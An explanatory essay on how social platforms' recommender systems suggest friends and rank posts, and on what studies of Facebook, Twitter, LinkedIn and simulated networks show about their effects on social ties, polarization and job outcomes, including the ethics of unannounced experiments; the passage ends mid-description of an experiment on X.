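# Recommender systems, social ties, and the line between assistance and manipulation

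## How platforms choose the people and posts they show

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a user sees and in what order, usually by predicting what the user will do with each one. Shops use recommenders to sell goods, and video services use them to pick the next film. Social platforms also apply them to people, suggesting new connections, reminding users of friends' birthdays, ordering friends' posts and bringing back old photographs.

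It is hard to establish whether any of this changes people's relationships, partly because platforms observe so little of them. A platform can count the links on its own site exactly, but it records only some of the contact between two people, who may also meet, phone each other or use another app. It cannot observe how close they feel. A feature might add millions of links without changing how much contact people have or how close they feel.

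### From candidates to a ranked list

*Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) is an unusually full account of a friend recommender, written by engineers at VK, a large Russian social network. The network they describe has 194 million users and 28 billion friendship links. Scoring every possible pair of users would be impractical, so the system first gathers a shortlist of plausible people for each user. One of its methods is the Adamic–Adar score, which adds 1/log(*d*) for each friend two people share, where *d* is the number of friends the shared friend has. A shared friend with 20 friends counts for nearly three times as much as one with 5,000, because knowing the same popular person is weak evidence that two people know each other.

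Next, a model estimates the probability that a user will add each candidate as a friend. VK's model takes each person's age, gender and number of friends as inputs, but profile details carry little information here, so the model relies mostly on the pattern of friendships. It is a graph neural network, which builds its description of a person from the descriptions of that person's friends, and of their friends in turn. A second model then ranks the candidates, using this estimate as one of its inputs.

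The platform then records a 1 if the user adds the suggested person and a 0 if the user ignores or hides the suggestion. It uses these records to train the next version of the model. If *f* is the probability the model gave, training assigns a penalty of −log *f* when the user added the person and −log(1 − *f*) when the user did not. For a predicted chance of 20%, the penalty is 1.61 if the user added the person and 0.22 if not. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty small, across 1.4 billion records in VK's case. VK periodically retrains the model from scratch, and by then the friendship network contains links that earlier suggestions helped to make.

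Posts go through much the same stages. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, Facebook first collects the posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500, further models predict how the user will respond to each, and the system sorts the posts by a relevance score. X, formerly Twitter, has published the general form of its score, which is a weighted combination of predicted engagements, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, replies and viewing time.

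The weights a company chooses can change which post comes first, even when the user's habits stay the same. In an invented example, a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 20. A friend's post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50. A stranger's video with a 30% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.32, so the friend's post comes first. If the company cuts the weight on replies to 5, the friend's post drops to 0.20 and the video comes first with a score just above 0.30.

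### Four features that touch on relationships

A people suggestion proposes that one user connect with another. For example, someone who starts a new job and adds two colleagues on Facebook might soon see a third under "People You May Know". Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* lists friends of friends and members of the same groups among the candidates. Facebook predicts whether the user will send a request and whether the other person will accept it. The signals it uses include the proportion of friends the two have in common and whether the suggested person has uploaded the user's contact details.

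A contact prompt is a notification that invites a user to message or greet someone they already know, such as a birthday reminder. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the predictions that help decide whether a notification reaches the user's phone, including whether the user will click it, open the app, or get annoyed enough to turn notifications off. None of the listed predictions is about whether the user will then write to the friend.

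Feed ranking orders posts by a predicted score instead of by time. A user might see a cousin's wedding photographs at the top of the feed and close the app before reaching a former neighbour's news about moving house.

Resurfaced memories are old posts or photographs that an app shows without being asked. For example, a phone may display a picture of its owner's college roommate from the same date six years ago. The owner may send it to the roommate, or may swipe it away and think about the roommate for the rest of the afternoon, which the app's logs will not record.

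### What a feature can do to a tie

Sociologists call a social relation between two people a tie. A link on a platform is not a very reliable sign of one. Tie strength is how close the tie is, and researchers measure it by counting contacts or mutual connections, or by asking people how close they feel. These measures can disagree widely. Two colleagues who exchange forty messages a day may lose touch within a month of one leaving, while two sisters who speak every few weeks may stay close for life.

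A feature can act on a tie in at least five ways, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A new link on a platform can record a tie that already exists offline. For example, two people who eat lunch together every day might become Facebook friends after the site suggests it.

A platform can revive a lapsed tie, as when a birthday reminder leads to the first phone call in nine years. It can also create a tie between people who would otherwise never have dealt with each other. The platform's records of this new tie look the same as its records of the lunch companions: one suggestion, one acceptance, and one new link.

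A platform's choice of posts can make an existing tie closer or more distant, and it is hard to predict which. Someone who sees a sister's posts every day might talk with her more, or might see no need to call because they already know her news.

Finally, a recommender system can let a tie fade by not showing a friend's posts. Meta lists, as one of the signals for Facebook's feed, how many times in the past week the user has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts. A few evenings of hurried scrolling could therefore push that friend's posts down the feed. The user then has fewer chances to respond to them, which may lower their ranking further. The two are still linked as friends on the platform, so a count of links would miss the change.

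### Why a click does not show that the suggestion caused the link

If Ana and Ben both know Carla, they are more likely to meet than two people with no friend in common. The forming of a link between two people who share a connection is called triadic closure, and most features that suggest people to users follow the same pattern. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) explain that a friend-of-friend recommender on Twitter takes the accounts a user follows, collects the accounts that those accounts follow, and ranks them by measures such as how many paths lead to each.

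The recommender picks the pairs of people who were most likely to connect anyway. This is a sensible way to find good suggestions, but it makes the effect of those suggestions very hard to measure.

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon, sees a winter hat recommended beside them and clicks on it. A simple count would credit the recommender with that click, but the shopper might well have searched for a hat anyway. To estimate how many views recommendations cause, the researchers examined nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people and found over 4,000 products whose pages had a sudden surge of visitors while direct visits to the product recommended alongside stayed flat. Since independent interest in the recommended product had not risen, they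 could attribute the extra clicks on it to the recommendation. They divided those clicks by the number of extra visitors to get the rate at which recommendations caused views. By this estimate, at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them.

That figure is for products, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for friendships. The share might be higher for colleagues, who can easily find each other by name, and close to zero for strangers, who can't search for someone they have never heard of.

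Counting clicks can also understate the effect. Su and colleagues point out that a user may learn of someone from a suggestion, not click on it, and follow that person later by another route.

Utushkin and colleagues, engineers at VK, state that their model predicts whether a user will accept a suggestion on the screen, not whether the friendship would form on its own. In a live comparison, their new system raised friend additions from recommendations by 16% over the old one. This is good evidence that the recommender improved, but weaker evidence that it created more friendships, because some users might otherwise have found the same people through search. To test this, a researcher would need to compare users who got the suggestions with similar users who did not, and count all their new links, however they arose. Platforms are well placed to run such comparisons. LinkedIn, for example,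 has randomly varied its suggestion algorithm across users.

### How much viewing time friends still get

Friends' posts have become a small part of what people see on the largest platforms. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), found that in January 2025 Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Over the previous two years, that share had dropped by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. Short videos from strangers, which Meta calls Reels, took over much of the time.

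The numbers come from Meta's own records, and Meta stood to benefit if they were low. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of monopolising a market for keeping up with friends and family, and Meta answered that people mostly use its apps to watch videos, as they do TikTok and YouTube. The court ruled for Meta in November 2025. Drecksler (2026) noted in *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC's monopoly case fails* that the FTC's appeal was pending in August 2026, with no date set for argument.

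In Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), friends' posts made up 19.2% of views in the American Facebook feed in the first quarter of 2026 and 20.2% in the second. The report counts views instead of time and leaves out advertisements and everything people watch outside the feed, so these figures probably don't show a recovery from the earlier 17%.

Meta's systems fill much of the remaining space with posts from accounts the user has no connection to. For these posts, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions such as how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like or share it. Friendships can still help a platform choose a stranger's video. *ConnectionMind* (2026) presents a Meta system that uses people's social connections to recommend videos, and watch time rose by 0.43% in a live test.

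The court found that people post less and now share mainly through private messages and group chats, and it largely rejected the explanation that ranking has buried their friends' posts. An internal Instagram presentation said the ranking algorithm was unlikely to be behind the decline and that Instagram was running out of friends' posts to show. The court also described longtime users' friend lists as often outdated archives of people they once knew. The court's explanation is fairly persuasive, but it treats posting as independent of ranking. Ranking affects who gets responses, and people who get fewer responses may post less.

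### What people do, what they say, and what they would endorse

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia treated users' behaviour as a better guide to what they want than surveys. The surveys supported the FTC's argument that users wanted more content from their friends than Meta was showing them. But when Facebook raised the amount of friends' content in some users' feeds by 20% and cut it by 20% in others', time on the app barely changed in either group. When Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, the users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app.

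Economists would call this a choice of revealed preference over stated preference. Revealed preference is what an observer infers people want from their behavior, and stated preference is what people say they want when asked. Philosophers add reflective preference, which is what a person endorses wanting after thinking about it.

A man who scrolls through videos for an hour every night has a revealed preference for videos. In a survey he ticks the box for more posts from friends, which is his stated preference. Thinking it over at the weekend, he wishes he had spent some of those evenings on the phone to an old friend, and he still wishes this when he considers how tired he usually is by nine o'clock. This is his reflective preference. He might instead have decided that his survey answer was just the respectable thing to say and that the videos were a decent way to rest. Instagram's experiment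 cannot distinguish these cases, because the extra time looks the same whether or not he is glad of it.

His wants may also change. After a year of videos, he may no longer feel much like phoning anyone. If the system's choices caused that change, it is an induced preference shift, and a recommender that goes by his current behaviour can satisfy him more easily than before.

A platform that reminds someone of a forgotten friend may be helping them do what they already wanted, or it may be manipulating them, meaning it influences them in a way that is wrong because of how the influence works. How can anyone tell the difference when the system also helps form the wants it serves?

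## Friend suggestions on Facebook and Twitter: before-and-after studies and long-run models

The simplest way to measure the effect of friend suggestions is to compare a platform just before and just after it introduced them. Facebook launched "People You May Know" on 26 March 2008, and Twitter launched "Who to Follow" on 30 July 2010. On both sites the number of new links jumped within days. The main problem with counting clicks on suggestions is that people would have made some of those links that same week anyway. Such links do not add to the jump in the total.

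### Facebook in New Orleans, March 2008

The Facebook evidence comes from New Orleans, one of the regional networks that users could join at the time. A team of computer scientists started from one user's profile and worked outwards through lists of friends, recording the date of each friendship where they could find it. They could read only visible profiles, and estimated that they reached 52% of the network's users.

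Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, used these records to estimate how much the launch changed the rate of new friendships. Their method, regression discontinuity, fits one line to the daily counts before the launch and another to the counts after it. The gap between the two lines on launch day is the estimated effect. For example, if the earlier line reaches 300 new friendships that day and the later one starts at 550, the estimated effect is 250 friendships a day. The method assumes that, without the launch, people would have kept adding friends along the earlier trend.

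Before the launch, the users in these records added an average of 314 links a day. Malik and Pfeffer estimate that the launch added between 201 and 356 links a day, an increase of 64% to 113%. The estimate depends on how closely the fitted lines follow short-term ups and downs, and the highest figure comes from a model that did badly in their checks. They describe the result as a near doubling, which is fair for the middle of the range.

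The launch also changed which people became friends. When two people become friends, they complete a triangle, a group of three who are all connected, with each friend they share. The average new link completed about six triangles before the launch and nearly ten afterwards, a rise of almost 64%, as one would expect from a system that looks for friends of friends. To check that this was not noise, Malik and Pfeffer repeated the analysis as if the launch had fallen on each of the other days. A clear gap appeared only on seven consecutive days, from two days before the real launch to four days after it.

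Zignani, Gaito and colleagues (2014), in *Link and Triadic Closure Delay*, had earlier found a similar rise in the same data, from about 1.5 triangles per new link to between three and four. Their starting figure was lower than Malik and Pfeffer's. Malik and Pfeffer treated undated friendships as if they had existed from the start, while Zignani and colleagues left them out, which would give new links fewer triangles to complete.

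### Old acquaintances or new ties?

These numbers do not show whether Facebook was recording existing friendships or helping to make new ones. Zignani and colleagues came closest to an answer by measuring each link's delay, the time between the day both people had joined Facebook and the day they became friends on it. Over the whole period, about a third of links had a delay of a week or less. In the week of the launch, 60% of new links had a delay of more than six months, and 20% had a delay of more than a year.

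The 60% covers every link made that week, including those that people would have made without suggestions. The share was probably higher among the links that suggestions added. Suppose that 300 links a day would have formed anyway, 30% of them after a long delay, and that suggestions added another 300. For 60% of all 600 links to have formed after a long delay, 270 of the added 300, or 90%, must have done so.

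Zignani and colleagues conclude that the suggestions revived long-dormant links. But the delay measures only how long both people had been on Facebook before becoming friends there, so it doesn't distinguish old ties from new ones. If two people joined in autumn 2006 and became Facebook friends the week the suggestions launched, their delay is about 18 months whether they had shared a flat in 2004 or were strangers with a mutual acquaintance.

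Data from the following months give some support to the idea that people were adding old acquaintances. After the summer of 2008, the mix of short and long delays returned to what it had been before the launch, as it would if people had worked through a backlog of friends they had never got round to adding. Strangers would not run out so quickly, since someone with 150 friends can easily have several thousand friends of friends. But triangles that had taken a long time to complete kept forming at a steady rate until the records end in January 2009, so people may not have finished the backlog.

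The number of shared friends is further evidence of this, because two people with ten friends in common have quite likely met. Most of the jump probably came from old acquaintances and the rest from new ties, but nobody can work out the proportions from the dates of links. Researchers would have to ask people when they met, or find out whether they were in touch before they linked. The New Orleans data do include posts on users' walls, such as birthday messages, and these posts are better evidence of contact than the links are.

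### Twitter, July 2010

On Twitter a user can usually follow someone without that person's agreement, so a new link is weaker evidence of a relationship than a Facebook friendship is. Su and colleagues, one of whom worked at Twitter, used the company's records to study the launch of its follow suggestions. Users created an average of 7.7 million links a day in the four weeks before the launch and 9.5 million a day in the four weeks after the rollout, which took about a week. This 22% rise remained after the researchers adjusted for the day of the week and growth in the number of users, and Twitter released no other major product at the time.

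Almost everyone gained followers faster than before, but the increase was larger for accounts that already had many. Accounts with up to 10,000 followers added new followers about 15% faster, and those with 100,000 or more added them about 50% faster.

Su and colleagues show that the explanation is probably not that Twitter recommended famous accounts far more often than their popularity justified. They model a friend-of-friend recommender as a two-step random walk. The walk moves from a user to a random account the user follows, then to a random account followed by that one. The recommender suggests the account where the walk ends.

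They then prove that, in a network wired at random, such a walk from another user ends at a given account with probability (*d*/*E*) × (1 − *ε*), where *d* is the account's number of followers and *E* is the number of follow links in the whole network. The correction *ε* is the ratio of the starting user's followers to the accounts that user follows, divided by *E* − 1. It is tiny in any large network, so the probability is very nearly *d*/*E*.

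For example, in a network with 1,000 follow links, an account with 50 followers receives about 5% of all recommendations, and one with five followers receives about 0.5%. If the starting user has as many followers as accounts they follow, the correction is 1/999, and the exact figure for the account with 50 followers is 4.995%.

In its last step, the walk moves along one of the follow links from whichever account it has reached. Because the network is wired at random, that link is about equally likely to be any of the 1,000 in the network, and 50 of those lead to the popular account. An account with ten times the followers has ten times as many links leading to it, so the walk is about ten times as likely to end there.

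The theorem holds fairly well in real networks, even though people cluster by city, profession and taste rather than connecting at random. In Twitter's logs from one week of October 2015, the number of recommendations per follower differed by at most a factor of two between accounts with a few followers and accounts with more than ten million. The most popular accounts received fewer recommendations per follower, probably because Twitter had adjusted its system to favour variety. Logs from 2010 no longer existed, so this check used a later version of the recommender.

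If recommendations are proportional to followers, they should raise every account's follower count by the same percentage. Growth sped up most for the biggest accounts because they had been growing more slowly. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3%. Suppose recommendations add 0.05 percentage points to both. The large accounts then grow by 0.15% a day, 50% faster than before, while the small ones grow by 0.35%, only 17% faster. These are close to the differences Su and colleagues observed.

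Large accounts grow slowly partly because their followers' audiences overlap. An account with 1,000 followers typically has about a million followers of followers, or 1,000 per follower. An account with a million followers has only about ten million, or ten per follower, so relatively few new people might discover it through someone they follow.

In the 2015 logs, users accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion. Some of the rich-get-richer effect therefore comes from people's own choices, and it is not obvious that a platform should try to cancel out that part.

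The number of follows that were returned is more relevant to personal relationships. The share of new links that people eventually returned fell slightly, from 38% to 36%, as more of the new follows went to celebrities. But there were so many more new links that the number returned still rose by about 17%, from about 2.9 million a day before the launch to 3.4 million after it, based on applying these percentages to the daily averages. However, many people follow back out of politeness and never speak.

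Suggesting popular accounts does not necessarily lead everyone to follow the same people. *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations* (Aiello and Barbieri, 2017) studied the blogging site Tumblr, separating links made shortly after a suggestion from links users made on their own. The typical suggested blog was about ten times as popular as the typical blog users found themselves. The study then grouped users who had joined within 30 days of each other and had so far followed the same blogs in the same order. Within these groups, users whose next follow came from a suggestion chose a wider variety of blogs than the others.

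The researchers suspect this happened because Tumblr shuffled its suggestions, so similar users saw different ones. The comparison is not conclusive, because people who act on suggestions may already have more varied tastes. People also use Tumblr mostly to follow interests, so the results may not apply to a site for keeping up with friends.

### What the launches leave open

Comparing a platform before and after a launch cannot rule out the effect of something else that happened in the same week. The Twitter study is fairly safe from this problem. For Facebook in New Orleans, the evidence that the launch caused the change is mainly how abrupt the change was and the rise in triangles, which a general surge of interest in Facebook would not obviously produce.

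It is harder to tell links that the suggestions created from links that they only sped up. Su and colleagues acknowledge that people would have made some of the extra links later without any suggestion. This matters especially for Facebook, because many of the launch-week links had been possible for months. If two old classmates would have found each other in 2009 anyway, the suggestion in March 2008 only connected them a year earlier. We cannot tell from a jump in daily links how many would have formed later anyway.

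These studies also cannot track the effect for long. Each platform gave suggestions to nearly everyone at about the same time, so there is no group of similar users without them to compare against. After a few weeks, researchers can estimate what would have happened without suggestions only by extending the earlier trend, which becomes less reliable the further it is extended.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, show how badly before-and-after comparisons can mislead. They simulated a growing network with and without suggestions, so they knew the true effect, and then calculated what a before-and-after comparison would have found. They measured clustering, which is how often a person's friends are also friends with each other. In one case the comparison gave about twice the true effect. In another it made a positive effect look negative,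 because clustering was already falling as the network grew. The launch studies are less exposed to this problem because they look for a sudden change, but a simple comparison of Twitter in 2010 with Twitter in 2015 would have it.

The 2008 and 2010 launches are also weak evidence of what suggestions do today. They reached people who had used a site for months or years without suggestions and had many links still to make. Someone who joins today sees suggestions on the first day and never builds up such a backlog. The systems have changed too, and some, like VK's, now learn from which suggestions people accept. Removing suggestions now might reduce a platform's new links by far more than 22%, or by far less if people have other ways to find each other.

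### Simulated networks

Researchers have mostly used simulations to study effects over years. They build an artificial network, have a recommender repeatedly make suggestions to its members, and watch what happens. This lets them rerun the same network without the recommender, but the results depend heavily on how they assume people behave.

Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Link recommendations*, examined how repeated suggestions affect minorities. Their networks had 1,000 members, and in the main experiments 30% belonged to a minority group. The researchers varied how strongly each group preferred to link to its own members, and ran each of five recommenders for 30 rounds. To measure the minority's visibility, they ranked members by PageRank, which gives people a higher score when important people link to them, and counted how many of the top 10% belonged to the minority.

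Three of the recommenders, including a version of Twitter's, usually left the minority's visibility about the same, but reduced it when members of both groups preferred to link to the other group. A recommender that matched people who follow the same accounts caused both large increases and large decreases in visibility. Node2Vec, which places members on a map of the network and suggests people who are nearby, had the mildest effect. It was also the only recommender that spread followers more evenly over time. A minority could gain links among its own members and still lose visibility.

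The model's key assumption is that every member accepts the top suggestion and drops a random existing link to make room. Ferrara and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which the rule for accepting suggestions made little difference. But Twitter users accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts at over three times the average rate, so the real effect on visibility could well be larger than in the model. A platform could test this with records of which suggestions people accepted and whom they later unfollowed, if it also knew who belonged to the minority. Ferrara and colleagues say they have not validated their results with real data.

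Zhang and colleagues simulated a network that grows as new members arrive. Each newcomer links to some strangers and then to some of those strangers' friends, while a recommender suggests links to everyone. At first, friend-of-friend suggestions made the number of links per person more equal. After the researchers switched the suggestions off, inequality rose well above what it would have been if there had never been any. Older members had gained many links through suggestions and newcomers did not get this help, so the well-connected became a shrinking minority.

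Suggestions also had indirect effects. Suppose the recommender links Amy to Bill, and later a newcomer, Fay, befriends Bill and meets Amy through him. The recommender never suggested Amy to Fay, but the two would not have met without the earlier suggestion. In the simulation, such links, which a count of accepted suggestions would miss, continued to form long after the suggestions stopped.

The weak point of this model is that only newcomers make friends on their own, while existing members gain links only through the recommender or through newcomers. This probably exaggerates how much suggestions matter and how unequal the network becomes once suggestions stop. The increase in inequality is also smaller if people drop an old link whenever they accept a new one. But people seem to drop links rather rarely on Facebook, where many longtime users' friend lists are out of date.

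Twitter's launch of friend suggestions is a partial test of the model, and the results do not match it very well. The share of new follows going to accounts with more than 10,000 followers rose straight away, from 25% to 29%, with no obvious period of levelling. One likely reason is that the simulated recommender picks any friend of a friend at random, while real ones favour people with many connections to the user. A proper test would need a platform to withhold suggestions from whole communities for several years, or to turn them off and publish the results.

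### Suggestions and opinions

In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) use simulations to argue that friend suggestions can change what people think, even if nobody is trying to avoid disagreement. In their model, people tend to link to others with whom they share many contacts. This produces tight clusters whose opinions drift apart, which the researchers describe as inadvertent echo chambers. When some people in the model moved towards opposing views they encountered and others moved away, linking people who shared few contacts made opinions more moderate.

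The model therefore depends on how people react to contacts who disagree with them. Researchers could measure this reaction by surveying users before and after they gain such a contact, ideally where the platform randomly chose whether to suggest the contact. Without random assignment, they could not tell whether the contact changed a user's views or those views were already changing.

Real platforms suggest friends based on shared interests as well as shared friends. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) includes both in one model. The chance that the system suggests a given person is *ρH* + (1 − *ρ*)*S*, where *H* is higher for people whose opinions are similar to the user's and *S* is higher for people who share more friends with the user. The weight *ρ* ranges from 0, where only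 shared friends count, to 1, where only opinions count.

Another setting controls how strongly the recommender favours the best match. Suppose there are only two candidates, one who shares four friends with the user and one who shares one. If the recommender chooses between them in proportion to the number of shared friends, their chances are 80% and 20%. If it uses the cube of that number, the ratio becomes 64 to 1, and the closer match has a chance of over 98%.

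In each round of the simulation, every person accepts one suggestion and drops a random old link. Everyone's opinion then fades slightly towards neutral and shifts towards those of their contacts. When the preference for similar people was weak, the whole network came to agree. When it was strong, the network split. Recommending people with similar opinions produced two camps of about equal size with no links between them, while recommending people with shared friends produced one large group and many small ones cut off from it.

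When the recommender strongly favoured similar opinions, adding a weak preference for shared friends kept the network connected and the opinions less extreme. A friend of a friend sometimes holds a different opinion, so a little of this matching can bring together people whom a purely opinion-based system would keep apart. In the work of Santos, Lelkes and Levin, by contrast, matching people by shared friends increased polarization.

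*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) describes a related simulation with less encouraging results. In one version, people can replace a contact with anyone who shares their opinion, while in the other they find replacements through friends of friends. The friend-of-friend version ended with more polarization and a network broken into many separate pieces.

Dantas Franco and colleagues chose settings under which a connected network always reaches agreement if its links stay fixed or change at random. Any lasting division in their model must therefore come from the suggestions. This is a sensible way to isolate their effect, but the model cannot show how much suggestions matter compared with television, family or a divisive election. To find out, a platform could randomly assign separate communities different weights for shared friends and shared interests in its suggestions,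 and survey members' opinions over several years.

Attempts to bring in real data have given mixed results. In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021) started from actual Twitter networks but simulated how opinions would change. In their simulations, some kinds of recommendation increased polarization and others reduced it. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarization, found no consistent relationship between the two, and more evidence about what people are exposed to than about what they come to believe.

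In their model, Dantas Franco and colleagues assume that all of a person's contacts influence that person's opinion equally, including newly added ones. On a real platform, feed ranking determines whether a new contact's posts appear at all, and people now spend little of their time on Facebook viewing friends' posts. A new link from a suggestion may therefore change a person's opinions much less than it does in the simulations, particularly if the two people never exchange a message.

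## Randomised experiments on suggested connections

The studies of Facebook's and Twitter's launches had no comparison group. A randomised experiment creates one by assigning each user to a version of a feature at random. Apart from chance differences, the groups should then differ only in the version they received. If one group ends up with more links, researchers can attribute the extra links to the feature.

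### LinkedIn, 2015 to 2019

The best-known experiments of this kind took place on LinkedIn. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* explains that LinkedIn's engineers had been trying out versions of "People You May Know" on random groups of members. Researchers from LinkedIn, MIT, Harvard and Stanford later used records of these experiments to test the sociologist Mark Granovetter's claim that acquaintances help people find jobs more than close friends do.

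LinkedIn's algorithm combined weighted predictions of whether a member would invite a given person to connect, whether that person would accept, and how much the two would interact afterwards. The engineers adjusted the predictions and weights and added new data, so that some versions suggested more people with many mutual connections and others more people with few.

The first wave of tests, in 2015, involved over 4 million members, who made over 19 million new connections. The second, in 2019, involved over 16 million members, who made about 2 billion connections, sent 70 million job applications and started 600,000 new jobs. Members in the second wave made about 125 connections each, nearly all of which they would have made under any version. On average, the versions tested in 2019 changed the number of new connections by less than one per member.

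The researchers measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was the number of messages the two people exchanged on LinkedIn. The other used mutual connections:

strength = *M* / (*D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ − *M* − 2)

Here *M* is the number of connections the two people share, and *D*ᵢ and *D*ⱼ are the total numbers of connections each has. The denominator counts everyone else connected to at least one of them. It subtracts *M* because *D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ counts shared connections twice, and 2 because the two people appear in each other's lists. If one member has 100 connections, the other has 80, and they share 10, the strength is 10/168, or about 0.06. If they had 1,000 and 800 connections and still shared 10, it would be below 0.006.

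### From random suggestions to jobs

A simple comparison of the networks of people who found jobs and people who did not would be misleading. Someone planning to leave a company may add dozens of contacts first, and an outgoing person may be good at both networking and interviews.

The researchers avoided this problem by using the random assignment as an instrument, meaning a source of differences in people's networks that is unrelated to their plans or personalities. Suppose members who got one version formed, on average, 0.2 more weak ties and applied for 0.02 more jobs than members who got the usual version. Dividing 0.02 by 0.2 gives 0.1 extra applications per extra weak tie. In the actual analysis, the researchers also had to separate the effects of weak and strong ties, which they could do because some versions changed the total number of ties and others mainly changed the mix.

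This works only if the version a member received affected their job prospects solely through new ties. If one version had also made people visit LinkedIn more often, the estimated effect of weak ties would include jobs that members found by browsing. The researchers report that the tests did not change job recommendations and did not noticeably change how much members posted, commented or sent messages.

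### The best number of mutual connections

In the experiment, a new tie became more likely to lead to a job as the number of mutual connections rose, up to a point, and then less likely. MIT Sloan puts the peak at about ten mutual connections. This result largely reversed the simple correlations, which had suggested that stronger ties led to more jobs. According to People Matters' *A huge LinkedIn study just showed which connections are better*, moderately weak ties were more than twice as effective as strong ones.

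The chance that any one new tie led to a job was well under 1%, so this is a doubling of a small number. The study counted a job as coming through a tie if the member and the connection had been linked for at least a year and the connection had started working at the company at least a year before the member joined. It did not check whether the connection had mentioned the vacancy or known about the application.

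Weak ties also led to more job applications overall, most clearly in industries that use a lot of software. Strong ties did better in less digital industries. The comparison between industries covers only applications in the three months after a test, because the 2019 wave was too recent for the researchers to follow people into new jobs.

When tie strength is measured by messages exchanged instead, the weakest ties led to the most jobs. This result is less certain because LinkedIn randomised which connections it suggested, not how much people then messaged each other. The measure also leaves out contact outside LinkedIn, so a member's sister might count as one of their weakest ties.

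### When the comparison group gains friends too

Each new link involves two users, which complicates any experiment that assigns users to groups individually. If Ana receives better suggestions and connects with Ben, who doesn't receive them, both gain a link and the difference in their number of links stays the same.

For example, suppose half of all users get better suggestions, and each of them starts one extra friendship with a random user as a result. These users gain the friendship they started and, on average, half of one that somebody else started. The other users gain only the half. The measured difference between the groups is one friendship per person, but giving the feature to everyone would add two per person.

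*Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) simulated this problem for features that lead users to add friends. An ordinary test captured a smaller share of a feature's full effect when the feature added more friends. Assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same experimental group helped, but it captured most of the effect only when the new friends were in the same cluster, as friends of friends usually are.

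LinkedIn's researchers reduced the problem by counting only the ties that each member started. They also found that the number of invitations members received did not differ between versions. Their results are therefore fairly good evidence about how one more tie affects one person, but weaker evidence about what would happen if LinkedIn suggested more acquaintances to everyone, since some people who gained jobs this way might have taken them from other members.

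### Members did not know they were in an experiment

Business Standard's *LinkedIn ran social experiments on over 20 million users for 5 years* (2022) reported that LinkedIn did not tell members the tests were under way. In a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished, Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, said the findings suggested that some users had better access to job opportunities than others. LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy. Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn scientist and co-author of the study, said, "No one was put at a disadvantage to find a job."

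Rajkumar's statement is hard to reconcile with the study's results. In 2019 several versions went to about 900,000 members each, and some versions led people to form fewer weak ties. If one such version reduced useful ties by 0.2 per member, and each of those ties would have added 0.2 percentage points to the chance of finding a job through a connection, then about 360 people missed a job they would otherwise have found that way. Each member's risk was tiny, and some of the 360 would have found work another way, but some people could still have lost out.

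A better defence is that LinkedIn had to use some version of the algorithm, and nobody knew beforehand which one was best for job seekers. Sinan Aral, the MIT professor who worked on the study, told the New York Times that the aim was to use what they learned to give everyone a better algorithm. By the time the story was published, LinkedIn had applied the findings to other features, such as a notice that a connection is hiring, but not to "People You May Know".

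Companies also run such tests all the time, according to Jordan News' *LinkedIn ran social experiments on 20 million users over five years*. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test on Pinterest, a site for collecting images, with about 12 million users in each group. Pinterest wanted people to return to images they had saved, and measures of return clicks rose by about 1%. If Pinterest had to ask permission for every test like this, it would probably run far fewer and make more of its changes without knowing their effects.

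In The Hastings Center's *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman argues that users did not consent to the study by accepting LinkedIn's terms. He counts 46 pages of terms and policies that a member would have to read to learn that LinkedIn can experiment on them. An ethics board at MIT approved the study, and as a private company LinkedIn was not legally bound by the federal rules on human research. Klugman replies that when telling people in advance would spoil a study, researchers normally get general agreement first and explain everything afterwards, but LinkedIn did neither.

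His objection is persuasive for experiments that could affect someone's livelihood, but much less so for a test of saved images. Researchers can also ask first in some job-market studies. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* describes a Twitter experiment on economists looking for academic posts, who gave informed consent before the researchers promoted any of their papers. If LinkedIn had asked all 20 million members to opt in, it would have been left with a small and unusual sample. But it could have told members that it was varying their suggestions, without saying which version they had, and let them opt out. This probably would not have ruined the comparison.

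### One mutual follower, assigned at random

People who share a friend often become friends, but they also tend to live near each other, like the same things and go to the same parties. In *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the mutual connection itself, using human-looking accounts they controlled on X.

The experiment had three kinds of account. A researcher-run account followed an ordinary user, Bea, who followed it back. The researchers then found Cal, who followed Bea but had no link to their account. They followed Cal from their account and recorded whether he followed it back.

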